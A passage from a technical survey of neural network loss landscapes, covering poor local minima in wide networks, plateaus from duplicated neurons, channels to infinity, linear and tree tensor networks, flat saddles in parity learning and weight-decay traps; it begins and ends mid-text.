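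Solutions from different optimisers can also be connected. Zhang and colleagues found a bent path from an AdamW model to a Muon model on which the validation loss, at the points they list, was at most 0.04 above the worse endpoint's. They also prove that such a path need not exist in a small network. Their example extends the earlier one with samples at x = 1 and x = −1 to several opposite pairs of inputs, which a two-layer ReLU network without biases must fit with only two neurons. Each neuron can be active on only one input of each pair, so changing which neuron fits which input leaves some sample with an output of zero on the way. AdamW limits the largest individual weight, and Muon limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix. For suitable data, these limits lead to solutions in different components, and every path between them has a loss of at least ½ at some point.

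## Wide networks that still have poor minima

When one layer has as many units as there are training examples, every poor local minimum has depth zero under the conditions given earlier, so a path that never goes uphill leads away from it. Gradient descent may not follow that path, because it uses only the slope at the current point, which can be zero where the path begins or point in another direction.

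### A plateau at every width

*Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2019) disproves a classical theorem that seemed to rule out poor minima in wide networks. The theorem stated that every local minimum is global for two-layer sigmoid networks with squared error and at least N neurons, provided that the samples all differ in some input coordinate.

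An example with three samples shows why. Suppose the inputs are −1, 0 and 1, the targets are 0, 3 and 0, and the network has any number m of sigmoid neurons with biases. If every input weight is zero, every bias is −ln 3 (about −1.10) and every output weight is 4/m, then each neuron outputs ¼ for every input, and the network outputs 1, the average of the targets. The errors are 1, −2 and 1, so the mean squared loss is 2.

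Suppose a small change to the parameters changes the three outputs by d₁, d₂ and d₃. The loss becomes

2 + (2/3)(d₁ − 2d₂ + d₃) + (1/3)(d₁² + d₂² + d₃²)

The squares cannot be negative. The bracket before them equals

Σⱼ aⱼ[σ(bⱼ − wⱼ) − 2σ(bⱼ) + σ(bⱼ + wⱼ)]

because the old outputs were all equal and cancel. The sigmoid curves upwards wherever its argument is negative, so each term in square brackets is zero or positive as long as the biases stay negative and the input weights stay small. The output weights are positive too, so no small change takes the loss below 2. With three or more neurons a perfect fit exists, so this is a poor local minimum, and the argument is the same for three neurons and three million.

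Gradient flow that starts close enough to this point settles on the surrounding plateau, at a loss of 2. The set of starting points that lead there therefore has positive volume, even though the minimum has depth zero.

With three neurons, each output weight is 4/3. To find a way out, we first lower a₂ to −1 and raise a₁ to 11/3, which keeps the sum at 4 and the loss at 2. The second neuron's negative output weight reverses the effect of the sigmoid's upward curve, so moving w₂ away from zero now lowers the loss, to about 1.92 at w₂ = 2. But the path starts with a flat stretch where gradient descent has no slope to follow, as on the two-neuron plateau solved by hand.

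The general construction follows the same plan for a network of any depth. Ding and colleagues set the first layer's weights to zero and choose the biases so that every hidden neuron receives the same input value for every sample. They then choose targets for which the errors sum to zero when weighted by a constant, an input coordinate or a product of two different coordinates. Of the second-order changes in the outputs, only those proportional to squared coordinates affect the loss, and they all increase it. Another setting of the weights, with a small negative output weight on one neuron in the last hidden layer, has a lower loss, which is why that layer needs at least two neurons.

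The construction requires an activation whose value, slope and curvature are all non-zero at some point, and any continuous activation is arbitrarily close to one of this kind. The construction works for almost all inputs, provided that the number of samples N is greater than n²/2 + 3n/2, where n is the number of inputs. With one input, three samples are enough. With 784 inputs, the theorem requires more than 308,504 samples, so it does not cover a training set of 60,000 images of that size.

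The targets have to be chosen precisely for the inputs, so a small random change to them could destroy the minimum. Ding and colleagues avoid this problem for two-layer sigmoid networks with one-dimensional input, N ≥ 6 samples and at least N neurons. They merge all the neurons into one and show that the one-neuron network has a strict local minimum. Strict minima survive small changes to the data, and splitting the neuron again gives a poor minimum of the wide network. The set of targets that produce poor minima therefore has positive volume.

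If the activation is linear on some interval, as the ReLU is, poor local minima can arise without specially chosen targets. When every hidden layer has more neurons than the network has inputs, all the neurons can operate inside the linear interval, where the network computes a linear function. The best linear fit is then a local minimum, and it is poor whenever the network could fit the data better. Yun and colleagues had already found such minima in networks with one hidden layer.

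Ding and colleagues originally conjectured that wide networks with a suitable activation have no poor minima. They proved it for one sample, and for two samples with one input and an activation such as the sigmoid, but their proof failed for three samples. Even with one sample, a poor minimum appears if the activation has a peak or trough where its value is zero, as −(z − 1)²/8 does in the single-neuron example near the start.

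### Plateaus made by copying a neuron

Weaker versions of the classical result do hold. According to *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (Petzka and Sminchisescu, 2018), Timothy Poston and colleagues proved that in sigmoid networks with one very wide hidden layer, a path of strictly decreasing loss starts arbitrarily close to every point that is not optimal. Others criticised them for using an unusual definition of a local minimum that excludes plateaus like the one above.

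Petzka and Sminchisescu describe how such plateaus arise, extending a construction by Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari. The construction starts with a narrow network at a strict local minimum and replaces a neuron with input weights w and output weight a by two copies with the same input weights and output weights λa and (1 − λ)a. The network computes the same function for every λ, so varying λ traces a line of constant loss in the wider network.

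Whether a point on this line is a minimum depends on what happens when the copies separate. Move the input weights of one copy by (1 − λ)δ and those of the other by −λδ. The first-order effects on the output cancel, and to second order the loss changes by

(1/N) · λ(1 − λ) · δᵀBδ, where B = Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) · a · σ″(w·xᵢ) · xᵢxᵢᵀ

If B is positive definite, meaning that δᵀBδ is positive for every non-zero δ, separating the copies raises the loss when λ is between 0 and 1, so every point on that segment of the line is a local minimum. If B is negative definite, the minima are the points with λ below 0 or above 1. If B has eigenvalues of both signs, the line contains no minima, because separating the copies in some direction lowers the loss.

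When B is positive definite, we can escape the plateau by changing λ until one copy has a negative output weight. The loss stays constant until λ passes 0 or 1, after which moving the copies apart can lower it. We can repeat the copying to add any number of neurons, so these plateaus exist at any width.

Petzka and Sminchisescu call such a plateau a non-attracting region of local minima. This is a connected set of local minima with equal loss, where every neighbourhood of the set contains a point from which a path that never goes uphill leads to a lower loss. In their example, x²(1 − y²), the local minima lie on the line x = 0 between y = −1 and y = 1. Past either end of this segment, moving x away from zero makes the function negative.

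The name describes which paths exist, not where gradient flow goes. From x = 0.1 and y = 0.5, gradient flow on this function ends at x = 0 and y ≈ 0.503, in the middle of the segment. Petzka and Sminchisescu warn that steepest descent can end in the region.

They prove that every poor minimum of a sufficiently wide network is of this kind. The result requires some hidden layer to have more neurons than there are training samples, and no later hidden layer to be wider than the one before it. It also assumes a single output, squared error loss, and a bounded, strictly increasing, analytic activation such as the sigmoid or tanh. Under these conditions, every parameter setting has a point arbitrarily close to it from which a path that never goes uphill leads to a perfect fit. Nguyen's theorem on bad valleys requires strictly decreasing widths and an unbounded activation, so the two results cover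 different networks.

Copying a neuron produces minima less often in the lower layers of a deep network. A neuron there feeds several neurons in the next layer, and its copies can split each outgoing weight in a different proportion, which adds directions in which the loss can fall. Copying a neuron at a minimum gives another minimum only if a further set of derivatives are all zero. These derivatives are always zero in the last hidden layer of a network with one output, but rarely elsewhere, so most points made by copying neurons in deeper networks are saddles.

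Training rarely ends on these plateaus in ordinary settings. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, trained networks with one to five hidden neurons on a function of two inputs, following gradient flow from many random starts. Between 10% and 30% of the runs without biases ended at a network with duplicated neurons, but almost none of the runs with biases did. A bias adds a row and a column to B, which makes it harder for all the eigenvalues to have the same sign.

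Petzka and Sminchisescu also expect a good random initialization to avoid the most degenerate plateaus, where all the neurons have identical input weights. They add that the noise in SGD would eventually move training off a plateau, although this can take a long time.

### Valleys that slope towards infinity

Gradient descent can fail to reach a global minimum even when the loss has no poor local minima. Nguyen illustrates this with a function of one variable whose local minima are all global, but which has a bad valley at each end. One such function is f(x) = 1 + (x² − 1)e^(−x²). Its only local minimum is f(0) = 0. It rises to about 1.135 at x = ±√2, then falls towards 1 on both sides without reaching it.

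Gradient flow that starts beyond √2 moves outwards forever, and its loss never gets below 1. It also slows down, taking more than 10,000 units of time to get from x = 2 to x = 4. The outer regions contain no minima, so there is no depth to measure, but they are spurious valleys because every path from them to x = 0 crosses the hump.

Nguyen's theorems rule out valleys of this kind when a layer is wide enough. But Nguyen warns that even when sublevel sets are connected, gradient descent from a bad start can drift to infinity while the loss keeps falling toward a poor value.

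The function f(x, y) = 1 + e^(−x) + y³/(1 + |y|³) has this property. It decreases as x grows and as y falls, so any two points in a sublevel set can move to a common large x and then to a common low y without increasing f. All its sublevel sets are therefore connected, and f gets arbitrarily close to zero. Yet the slope in the y direction vanishes at y = 0. From any start with positive y, which is half of all starting points, gradient flow approaches y = 0 without crossing it while x grows without limit, and the loss tends to 1.

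Neural networks also have minima at infinity, where some parameters are infinite and the loss in the limit is lower than at all sufficiently large finite values. Petzka and Sminchisescu prove that the squared loss of a sigmoid network has such a minimum for almost every data set if each hidden layer has at least two neurons, no matter how wide the network is. The minimum is poor unless the network can do no better than a constant output.

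### Channels between two nearly equal neurons

Martinelli and colleagues found another route to infinity, which training often takes. Two neurons develop almost the same input weights, while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions. To see what such a pair computes, write the input weights as w + εΔ and w − εΔ, where Δ is a vector of length 1, and the output weights as c/2 + a/(2ε) and c/2 − a/(2ε). As ε shrinks, the difference between the two neurons divided by 2ε approaches a derivative, so the pair's output tends to

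c·σ(w·x) + a(Δ·x)·σ′(w·x)

The second term is a gated linear unit, which multiplies a linear function of the input by a gate that also depends on the input. If σ is softplus, the gate is the sigmoid, which varies between 0 and 1. A pair of neurons can therefore approximate a gated linear unit, which the network does not contain, but cannot match it exactly at any finite parameter values.

The following table shows this for softplus neurons with one input, w = 1, a = 1 and c = 0. The last column gives the difference between the pair's output at x = 1 and its limit, 0.731.

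| ε | Input weights | Output weights | Error at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 0 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 and 0.9 | 5 and −5 | 0.00015 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 and 0.99 | 50 and −50 | 0.0000015 |

Each tenfold increase in the output weights makes the error about 100 times smaller. Martinelli and colleagues derive that the loss approaches its limit in the same way, with an excess proportional to ε². The slope along the channel is proportional to ε³, so it falls by a factor of 1,000 from one row to the next. Under gradient flow, the output weights therefore grow only as the fourth root of time, so making them ten times larger takes about 10,000 times as long.

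Training with finite steps stops much earlier. The floor of the channel gets flatter, but its walls get steeper, with curvature growing like 1/ε². Gradient descent with step size η becomes unstable where the curvature exceeds 2/η, so it cannot get much further than ε of order √η. In a small test problem, SGD and Adam entered a channel easily and then got stuck near its entrance. Unless inspected closely, the result looks like an ordinary flat minimum with finite weights.

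To measure how common the channels are, Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 small networks from a standard random initialization, on targets ranging from smooth to very bumpy. They counted a network as in a channel if its weights had become very large, two neurons had nearly parallel input weights, and at least 90% of each update was along the channel. Training had a substantial probability of reaching a channel on every kind of target, and a higher probability on bumpier ones. Channels appeared in every layer of the deeper networks, and some involved three or more neurons.

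These channels are not necessarily bad places for training to end. Their losses were distributed similarly to those at minima with finite weights. In one example with two neurons, the best possible solution lies at the end of a channel, and there is also a second, worse channel. The networks had at most 16 neurons per layer and far more training samples than neurons, so the theorems about wide layers don't apply to them. The experiments don't show whether a barrier separates a given channel from a better solution.

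### Closing off infinity with a penalty

Liang, Sun and Srikant (2019), in *Revisiting Landscape Analysis in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that a good landscape should have neither poor minima nor decreasing paths to infinity. They point out that even the loss (xyz − 1)², for a chain of three weights without an activation, has such a path, although all its local minima are global. Along the points x = −1/k, y = √k, z = 1/k, the loss falls towards 1 as k grows, while the lowest possible loss is 0. Gradient flow would not follow this path, because it keeps x² − y² and y² − z² constant. The weights could then only diverge together, which would make the loss grow without bound. Networks with nonlinear activations have no such general guarantee against divergence.

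Their remedy is a penalty on every weight, which makes the loss grow without limit in all directions. The difficulty is that a penalty can create poor minima of its own. Liang and colleagues avoid this for two-layer networks that sort samples into two classes, using the activation max(0, z)² and at least N + 1 neurons. The penalty on neuron j is

(λⱼ/3) · (|aⱼ|³ + 2(|wⱼ|² + bⱼ²)^(3/2))

with a separate strength λⱼ for each neuron. For almost every choice of sufficiently small strengths, the network classifies every training sample correctly at every local minimum.

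The proof first shows that every stationary point has at least one neuron whose weights are all zero. If neuron j is active at a stationary point, its strength λⱼ must be an eigenvalue of a matrix that depends on N numbers, the slopes of the loss on the N samples. If all N + 1 neurons were active, N + 1 strengths would have to equal eigenvalues that depend on only N numbers, which is impossible for almost every choice of strengths.

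If the idle neuron's weights grow to size δ, the fit and the penalty both change in proportion to δ³. At a local minimum, the improvement in the fit cannot outweigh the penalty for any direction of these weights. When λⱼ is small enough, this is possible only if every sample is already on the correct side.

The guarantee concerns classification errors, so a local minimum may still have a higher penalised loss than the global minimum. The required width is close to the least possible, because for networks with m ≤ N neurons, Liang and colleagues construct data for which some local minimum misclassifies at least a fraction 1 − m/N of the samples. If a quadratic function of the n inputs separates the two classes, 2n + 4 neurons with the activation z² are enough, however many samples there are. They also extend the result to a class of deep convolutional networks, but these networks need many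 more than N neurons in the last hidden layer.

### What gradient flow conserves

As in the worked example, gradient flow keeps c = |w|² − a² constant for each ReLU neuron, where |w| is the length of its input weight vector. Gradient flow therefore never leaves the set of parameters that share its initial values of c, which can keep it from reaching a better solution. Nurisso and colleagues study the shape of this set.

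If c is negative, then a² = |w|² + |c| is positive, so the output weight can never reach zero or change sign. If c is positive, the input weight vector w can never be zero. This is harmless with two or more inputs, because w can rotate to any direction without passing through zero. With one input, w is a single number that cannot change sign without passing through zero, which is how the neurons in the worked example got trapped on one side.

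For a network with one output and at least two inputs, the set therefore splits into 2ᵏ separate pieces, where k is the number of neurons with negative c. Many of these pieces contain the same functions with the neurons in a different order, so there are only k + 1 kinds of piece, one for each possible number of positive output weights among the k neurons. With at least two inputs and two outputs, each neuron's input and output weight vectors can both rotate, so the set is connected.

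Nurisso and colleagues tested this by training two ReLU neurons on the target −(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1. When both neurons started with positive output weights and negative c, the output weights stayed positive and training failed. The network could not output a negative number, so its mean squared error could not fall below 7/6, the error from always outputting zero. When c was changed to a positive value for one neuron, that neuron's output weight could become negative, and the network learned the target.

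The same obstruction exists in networks whose sublevel sets are all connected. One example is a two-layer ReLU network with N + 1 neurons, each with a bias. Gradient flow conserves |w|² + b² − a² for each neuron, where w is its input weight vector, b its bias and a its output weight. Suppose every neuron starts with a > √(|w|² + b²), and one of the N samples has target −1. Every output weight then stays positive, so without a bias on the output, the network's output on that sample stays at or above zero and the loss never falls below 1/N. A path to a perfect fit exists, but it has to change the sign of an output weight.

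This is unlikely in large, randomly initialized networks. If all weights have the same Gaussian distribution, c is negative for a neuron without a bias with probability 29% for two inputs and about 1% for ten. Training fails completely only if too few neurons with the required sign remain. Initializing every neuron with |w| > |a| removes the obstruction when there are at least two inputs.

A test on a breast cancer data set suggests that the effect is gradual. Nurisso and colleagues trained networks with two to nine hidden neurons, varying how many had positive c, from 100 random starts per setting. The average test loss fell as the number of neurons with positive c rose, and it depended on that number rather than on the fraction of neurons with positive c.

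### Random starts and very wide networks

The examples of failure involve special starting points. From a random start, gradient descent on a very wide network provably reaches a global minimum with high probability. Each neuron needs to move only slightly for the network to fit the data. Over such small distances the output depends almost linearly on the parameters, and the squared error of a linear model is convex. Researchers call this regime lazy training.

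Ding and colleagues state that the proofs available in 2019 required at least on the order of N⁶ neurons, where N is the number of training samples. Liang and colleagues cite, as an example, a requirement of N²⁴ neurons in every layer. Ignoring constant factors, 1,000 samples would need 10¹⁸ neurons under the first requirement and 10⁷² per layer under the second. For 60,000 images, the first requirement gives about 5 × 10²⁸ neurons. These widths are sufficient but not necessary, and they come from the first generation of such proofs.

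Networks covered by the guarantee can still have poor minima. The plateau with three samples exists even at a width of 10¹⁸, but it requires all the input weights to be close to zero, and a random start is extremely unlikely to be near it. A wide network also almost certainly starts with many output weights of each sign, so the conservation law cannot leave it with weights of only one sign.

Lazy training, in which parameters stay close to their starting values, may not describe how practical networks learn. Ding and colleagues cite numerical evidence from Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach that parameters do not stay close to those values in ordinary training. If so, convergence proofs that assume lazy training don't explain why ordinary training succeeds.

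## Linear networks and tree tensor networks

The theorems about nonlinear networks rule out spurious valleys only at large widths, and even very wide networks can have plateaus of poor local minima. Linear networks, which have no activation function, have no spurious valleys at any width when the loss is squared error. Tree tensor networks, an extension of linear networks that can compute logical formulas, also have no spurious valleys if they can represent the target exactly. Training them can still be very slow because some of their saddle points are extremely flat.

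### A chain of two weights

The smallest linear network has one hidden neuron and computes f(x) = vwx. With a single sample, x = y = 1, its loss is (vw − 1)². This is the earlier example, whose sublevel sets below level 1 split into two pieces, each containing global minima.

Gradient flow almost always avoids the saddle at the origin. It keeps v² − w² constant, and it ends at the origin only if it starts on the line v = −w. From every other start, it reaches a perfect fit.

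With a second hidden neuron, v and w become vectors with two components, and the loss becomes (v·w − 1)². The loss is zero at both v = w = (1, 0) and v = w = (−1, 0). Rotating both vectors together through half a turn leads from one solution to the other and keeps v·w equal to 1.

All sublevel sets are now connected, because every point has a path to v = w = (1, 0) along which the loss never rises:

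- If v·w is positive, we move w in a straight line to the multiple of v that gives the same product. We then rescale the vectors so that v has length 1, bring the product to 1, and rotate both vectors to (1, 0).
- If v·w is zero or negative, we first shrink v to zero, which brings the loss to 1 without raising it. We then set w to (1, 0) and increase v to (1, 0), which lowers the loss to zero.

### Linear networks of any depth and width

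A linear network with K layers computes f(x) = W_K ⋯ W₂W₁x, where each W is a matrix of weights. The product is a single matrix, so adding layers does not let the network compute new functions. A layer of r neurons limits the rank of the product to at most r, so a narrow layer can restrict the functions the network computes. Training is non-convex at any depth above one, since the loss depends on products of weights.

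Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved in 1989 that every local minimum of a two-layer linear network with squared error is global. In 2016, Kenji Kawaguchi extended this to linear networks of any depth and any widths, and showed that every other stationary point is a saddle. His theorem requires some conditions on the data, such as inputs that vary in every direction. Zach Furman and colleagues recount this history in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*.

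These results do not rule out a valley that slopes down towards infinity and has no lowest point. Venturi and colleagues rule it out by proving that a linear network with squared error has no spurious valleys, whatever the depth, widths and data. For instance, on the diverging path described earlier for the loss (xyz − 1)², x is negative and yz is positive, so increasing x until xyz = 1 lowers the loss steadily to zero.

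### How a narrow linear network changes its mind

Suppose a network has two inputs and two outputs, and must fit two samples: (1, 0) with target (2, 0), and (0, 1) with target (0, 1). The loss is the sum of the squared errors. With one hidden neuron, the lowest possible loss is 1, which the network reaches by fitting the first sample and outputting zero on the second. If it instead fits the second sample and outputs zero on the first, it is at a stationary point with loss 4.

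In the worked example, a single ReLU neuron had to cross a pass to switch from one sample to the other. A linear neuron can avoid the pass by turning gradually. If its input weights are (sin t, cos t), the best output weights are (2 sin t, cos t), and the loss is 4 − 3 sin² t, which falls steadily from 4 to 1 as t goes from 0 to 90 degrees.

Venturi and colleagues generalise this rotation to any two-layer linear network. They first move the output weights to their best values for the current input weights. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the loss then depends only on the subspace of input directions that the hidden neurons respond to. Each direction in this subspace reduces the loss by some amount.

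The path starts with the direction that would reduce the loss most and rotates the closest direction in the neurons' subspace towards it. It then repeats this for the next best direction, and so on. The loss never rises during a rotation, because each rotation replaces a less useful direction with a more useful one. At the end, the subspace contains the best directions that the width allows. A change of coordinates extends the argument to other input distributions.

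The sublevel sets of this example can still be disconnected:

| Hidden neurons | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible loss | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor local minima | none | none | none |
| Barrier between global minima | 3 | 1 | 0 |

With one neuron, the global minima form two branches with opposite signs. To move between them, the input weights must either pass through a direction orthogonal to the first sample, where the loss is at least 4, or shrink to zero, where it is 5. The barrier is therefore 4 − 1 = 3. With two neurons, the earlier determinant argument for a network with two outputs shows that any path between the two families of zero-loss solutions must reach a loss of at least 1.

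### Connected sublevel sets in wide linear networks

The third column of the table is a case of a theorem by Freeman and Bruna. They prove that every sublevel set of a linear network is connected if each hidden layer is wider than the smaller of the input and output layers. For two-layer networks, they extend this to a loss with weight decay.

The proof removes one hidden layer at a time. Suppose there are fewer outputs than inputs, so the last hidden layer is wider than the output. Multiplying the last two weight matrices gives a network with one fewer layer. Repeating this leaves a single matrix. The loss is convex in that matrix, so the line segment between any two points of a sublevel set stays in the set.

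Finally, we split the merged matrix back into its two factors along the whole path. We move the last weight matrix from its initial to its final value through matrices of full rank. Since these matrices have full rank and more columns than rows, we can always choose the other factor to give the required product, and we can make this choice continuously along the path. If the last matrix does not have full rank at the start, we can first move it to full rank at constant loss, as in Nguyen's proof for nonlinear networks.

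The hidden layer must be strictly wider because full-rank square matrices do not form a connected set, which is also why Nguyen's proof needs strictly decreasing widths.

Freeman and Bruna also state that every point has a path to the lowest loss along which the loss strictly decreases. This condition would exclude non-strict poor minima as well as strict ones.

### Why a bottleneck needs squared error

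The argument for wide linear networks works for any loss that is convex in the outputs. But Furman and colleagues cite a result by Matthew Trager and colleagues that linear networks with a bottleneck can have spurious stationary points with losses other than squared error.

The one-neuron example gains a poor local minimum if errors on the two zero targets count three times as much as the others. The minimum is the network that fits only the second sample, with input weights (0, 1) and output weights (0, 1). Changing the first input weight to p and the first output weight to r, both small, moves the network's output on the first sample towards its target, which lowers the loss by about 4pr. But two outputs that should be zero become p and r, which raises the loss by about 3(p² + r²). The increase is always larger, because 4pr is at most 2(p² + r²).

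This minimum has loss 4, while the global minimum has loss 1. The lowest path out of it peaks at a loss of 4.125, where the network outputs 1/8 instead of 2 on the first sample and 5/8 instead of 1 on the second. The minimum's depth is therefore 1/8. Under ordinary squared error, the same point is a saddle.

### Networks that compute logical formulas

A tree tensor network can represent simple logic that a linear network cannot, such as whether two inputs are both on. Each of its nodes receives one or more vectors and produces an output that is linear in each vector when the others stay fixed. The simplest example with two inputs is the product xy, which is linear in x and in y separately but not jointly.

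The nodes of a tree tensor network form a tree, in which each node passes its output to a single parent and each input enters only once. The connection between two nodes is called a bond. Its dimension is the length of the vector it carries and plays the same role as the width of a layer. If every node has only one input, the tree is a chain and the model is a linear network.

To represent logic, we write the value 0 as the vector (1, 0) and the value 1 as (0, 1). A gate such as AND then becomes a node with 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 weights, one for each combination of two input values and an output value. Connecting such gates gives any formula in which each variable appears once. One example is parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the n input bits are 1. It takes n − 1 XOR gates, each of which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Parity of 32 bits therefore takes 31 gates with 248 weights,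 although there are about 4.3 billion possible inputs.

### Why their poor minima have depth zero

Furman and colleagues assume that the loss is squared error averaged over all possible inputs and that the network can represent the target exactly. The first of their two main theorems is that every stationary point that is not a global minimum is rank-deficient, meaning that some node uses fewer than all the dimensions of a bond.

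The second states that every minimum-norm local minimum is global and has zero loss. A point is minimum-norm if no other parameters that compute the same function have a smaller sum of squares. In the chain of two weights, this means v and w have the same absolute value.

The proof of the second theorem shows that a minimum-norm stationary point that is not optimal cannot be a local minimum. Such a point has unused dimensions in its bonds, and because its norm is minimal, the nodes at both ends of a bond have zero weights in these dimensions. The proof takes a group of N nodes joined by such bonds and adds a component of size t in the unused dimensions to every node in the group. If only some of the nodes changed, the output would stay the same, because an unchanged neighbour would multiply the new components by zero. The output therefore changes by exactly tᴺ times a fixed pattern. We can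 choose the pattern so that it reduces the error, and then the loss falls for every small enough t > 0.

Without the minimum-norm condition, poor local minima can exist. Furman and colleagues give an example in which three 3 × 3 matrices each transform one input, and a core of 27 weights combines the results. The target has 27 entries, three equal to 1 and the rest 0. At the poor local minimum, the network reproduces two of the three ones, and half the sum of squared errors is ½.

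All three matrices block the third component of their input, so many of the core's weights have no effect, but six of these weights equal 1. If a matrix starts to let the third component through, the six weights produce unwanted outputs. These outputs raise the loss by an amount that grows with the square of the change, while any decrease in the loss grows only with its cube. Any small change therefore leaves the loss at ½ or raises it.

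To escape, we first set the six idle weights to zero, which does not change the output. We then increase four weights together from 0 to 1, one in the core and one in each matrix. When these four weights equal t, the loss is ½(1 − t⁴)², which decreases monotonically to zero as t increases to 1.

The paper's corollary on non-increasing paths generalises this escape. From any non-optimal point, the parameters can move at constant loss to a minimum-norm point and then downhill. The minimum-norm points below any given loss form a bounded set, so every valley has a lowest point instead of sloping off to infinity. Together, these facts rule out spurious valleys.

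Gradient flow that starts at a minimum-norm point passes only through minimum-norm points, just as it keeps v² − w² at zero in the chain of two weights. A random start is not exactly minimum-norm, however small its weights, and gradient flow preserves the imbalance. Weight decay removes the imbalance over time.

### What the assumptions leave out

Assuming that the network can represent the target exactly is restrictive, because noise in the data usually makes this false. Linear networks with squared error have no poor local minima even without this assumption, but tree tensor networks can have them. If three or more nodes each transform one input and every bond has dimension 1, fitting a target means finding its best approximation by a product of vectors. Furman and colleagues note that this problem has poor local minima for typical targets that the network cannot represent.

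The theorems concern the population loss, which weights every possible input equally. A real training set contains only some inputs and gives the others zero weight, so the theorems do not cover its training loss. Unequal weights created the poor minimum of depth 1/8 in the linear example, although that network also could not represent its target. The theorems are more relevant to SGD that draws new samples at every step, because its steps follow the gradient of the population loss on average.

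The tree shape also matters. Furman and colleagues cite a proof that tensor networks whose nodes form a ring can have poor local minima even when they have far more parameters than they need. The theorems do not cover neural networks with bilinear activations, which multiply two linear functions of the input, because these networks correspond to trees that can copy their inputs.

Furman and colleagues checked their two main theorems in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. AI models wrote the formal proofs, and the researchers confirmed that the formal statements match the theorems in the paper. Formalising the proofs exposed a gap in the original argument for the case where the target is zero everywhere, and the researchers closed it. They did not formalise the corollary about non-increasing paths, because its proof relies on more advanced algebra and geometry.

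### Targets that gradient descent cannot learn

Although these landscapes have no spurious valleys, gradient descent cannot learn some of the functions that tree tensor networks represent. Each subset of the n input bits has its own parity function, so there are 2ⁿ of them. Michael Kearns proved in 1998 that no method relying on approximate averages over the data can learn all of them in a number of steps polynomial in n. This includes gradient descent on the full data with limited-precision gradients. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues later extended the result to SGD, with limits on the precision and batch size.

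The obstacle is that the gradient contains almost no information about which parity is the target. The gradient depends on the target only through the target's correlations with functions determined by the current parameters. Different parities are uncorrelated over random inputs, so no single function can correlate well with many of them. With 50 bits, the squared correlation between a given function and a randomly chosen parity averages about 10⁻¹⁵ or less. The training steps are therefore almost the same for nearly every target.

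Other methods can learn parities easily. Given slightly more than n exact samples, solving a system of linear equations modulo 2 usually identifies the subset. ReLU networks with width proportional to n can also represent every parity, so gradient descent faces the same limit when training them.

### A saddle that hides the way down

Furman and colleagues study the parity of all n bits, where n is a power of two and at least 4, to see how this difficulty might appear in the landscape. They examine the point where every weight of every node equals ½. The network there outputs ½ for both possible answers on every input, so it is no better than guessing, although they describe it as having "halfway" learned the target. Its loss is 1/8.

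A straight line in parameter space leads from this point to a perfect solution, in which every node is an XOR gate. After a fraction s of the distance, the loss is

L = ⅛(1 − sⁿ⁻¹)²

The loss decreases along the entire line, so there is no barrier. But for large n, almost all of the decrease happens near the end. The table shows how much of the initial loss is gone at three points along the line.

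| Input bits | After 10% of the distance | After 50% | After 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2% | 23% | 93% |
| 8 | 0.00002% | 1.6% | 73% |
| 16 | 2 × 10⁻¹³% | 0.006% | 37% |
| 32 | 2 × 10⁻²⁹% | 9 × 10⁻⁸% | 7% |

Furman and colleagues prove that moving a small distance d from the saddle in any direction can lower the loss by at most a constant times d^(n/2 + 1). The tree has n/2 nodes that read the input bits, two bits each. If the output of any of these nodes does not depend on its bits, the network's output is uncorrelated with the parity, so a first-order improvement in the fit requires all of them to change together. The root node must also change, so n/2 + 1 nodes must change in total.

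In the paper's terms, the saddle has order at least n/2. An ordinary saddle, from which the loss falls with the square of the distance, has order 1. Furman and colleagues conjecture that the exact order is n − 2, which would make the straight line as good as any other direction. They checked the conjecture numerically for 4 and 8 bits.

High-order saddles greatly slow gradient flow. A chain of K weights with the loss (w₁w₂⋯w_K − 1)² has a saddle of order K − 1 at the origin. If all the weights start at 0.01, the time they take to reach ½ is about 2 units when K = 2, 49 when K = 3, 2,500 when K = 4 and 6 × 10¹⁴ when K = 10. In linear networks the order depends mainly on the depth, whereas in the parity example it grows with the number of input bits.

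Furman and colleagues propose that flat saddles explain why parities are hard to learn, but they do not prove this. Their bound describes the loss around one chosen point, and they do not show that training from a random start passes near it. Kearns's theorem also concerns an unknown subset of the bits, while the saddle belongs to one known target, which training could reach at once from a suitably chosen start.

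## Weight decay, noise and the time needed to cross a barrier

The saddle in the parity example is extremely flat, but it has an exit path that never goes uphill. Weight decay, a standard part of modern training, can turn a flat saddle into a true minimum with positive depth. Gradient flow cannot leave such a minimum, and noisy training can leave it only after a time that grows exponentially with the depth.

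### A minimum that the penalty creates

Take a chain of three weights with target 1 and a penalty of strength β:

L = ½(xyz − 1)² + (β/2)(x² + y² + z²)

Without the penalty, the origin is a saddle. If all three weights grow from 0 to a small size t, the fit improves by about t³, but the penalty rises by (3β/2)t². For small t the rise in the penalty is larger, so the origin is a strict local minimum for every positive β.

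For a given product p = xyz, the penalty is smallest when the three weights have equal size, where it equals (3β/2)|p|^(2/3). Any path from the origin to a better solution passes through every value of p in between. The depth of the origin is therefore the highest value of ½(p − 1)² + (3β/2)p^(2/3) over those values of p, minus the loss of ½ at the origin.

| Penalty strength β | Loss at the origin | Loss at the pass | Depth of the origin | Loss at the other minimum |
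|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.0005 | 0.145 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.504 | 0.004 | 0.278 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.514 | 0.014 | 0.399 |
| 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.532 | 0.032 | 0.493 |

For small β the depth is about β³/2. Above β ≈ 0.397 the origin is the global minimum, and above 0.47 the other minimum disappears.

Adding neurons does not remove this trap. In any linear or ReLU network with three or more layers and no biases, small weights of size t produce outputs of order t³ or smaller, while the penalty is of order t². The origin is therefore a strict local minimum at every width, and it is a poor one whenever β is small enough that other weights give a lower total loss. Ordinary random initializations are far from the origin, so the trap matters mainly for networks that have already lost some of their weights.

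### Two-layer linear networks

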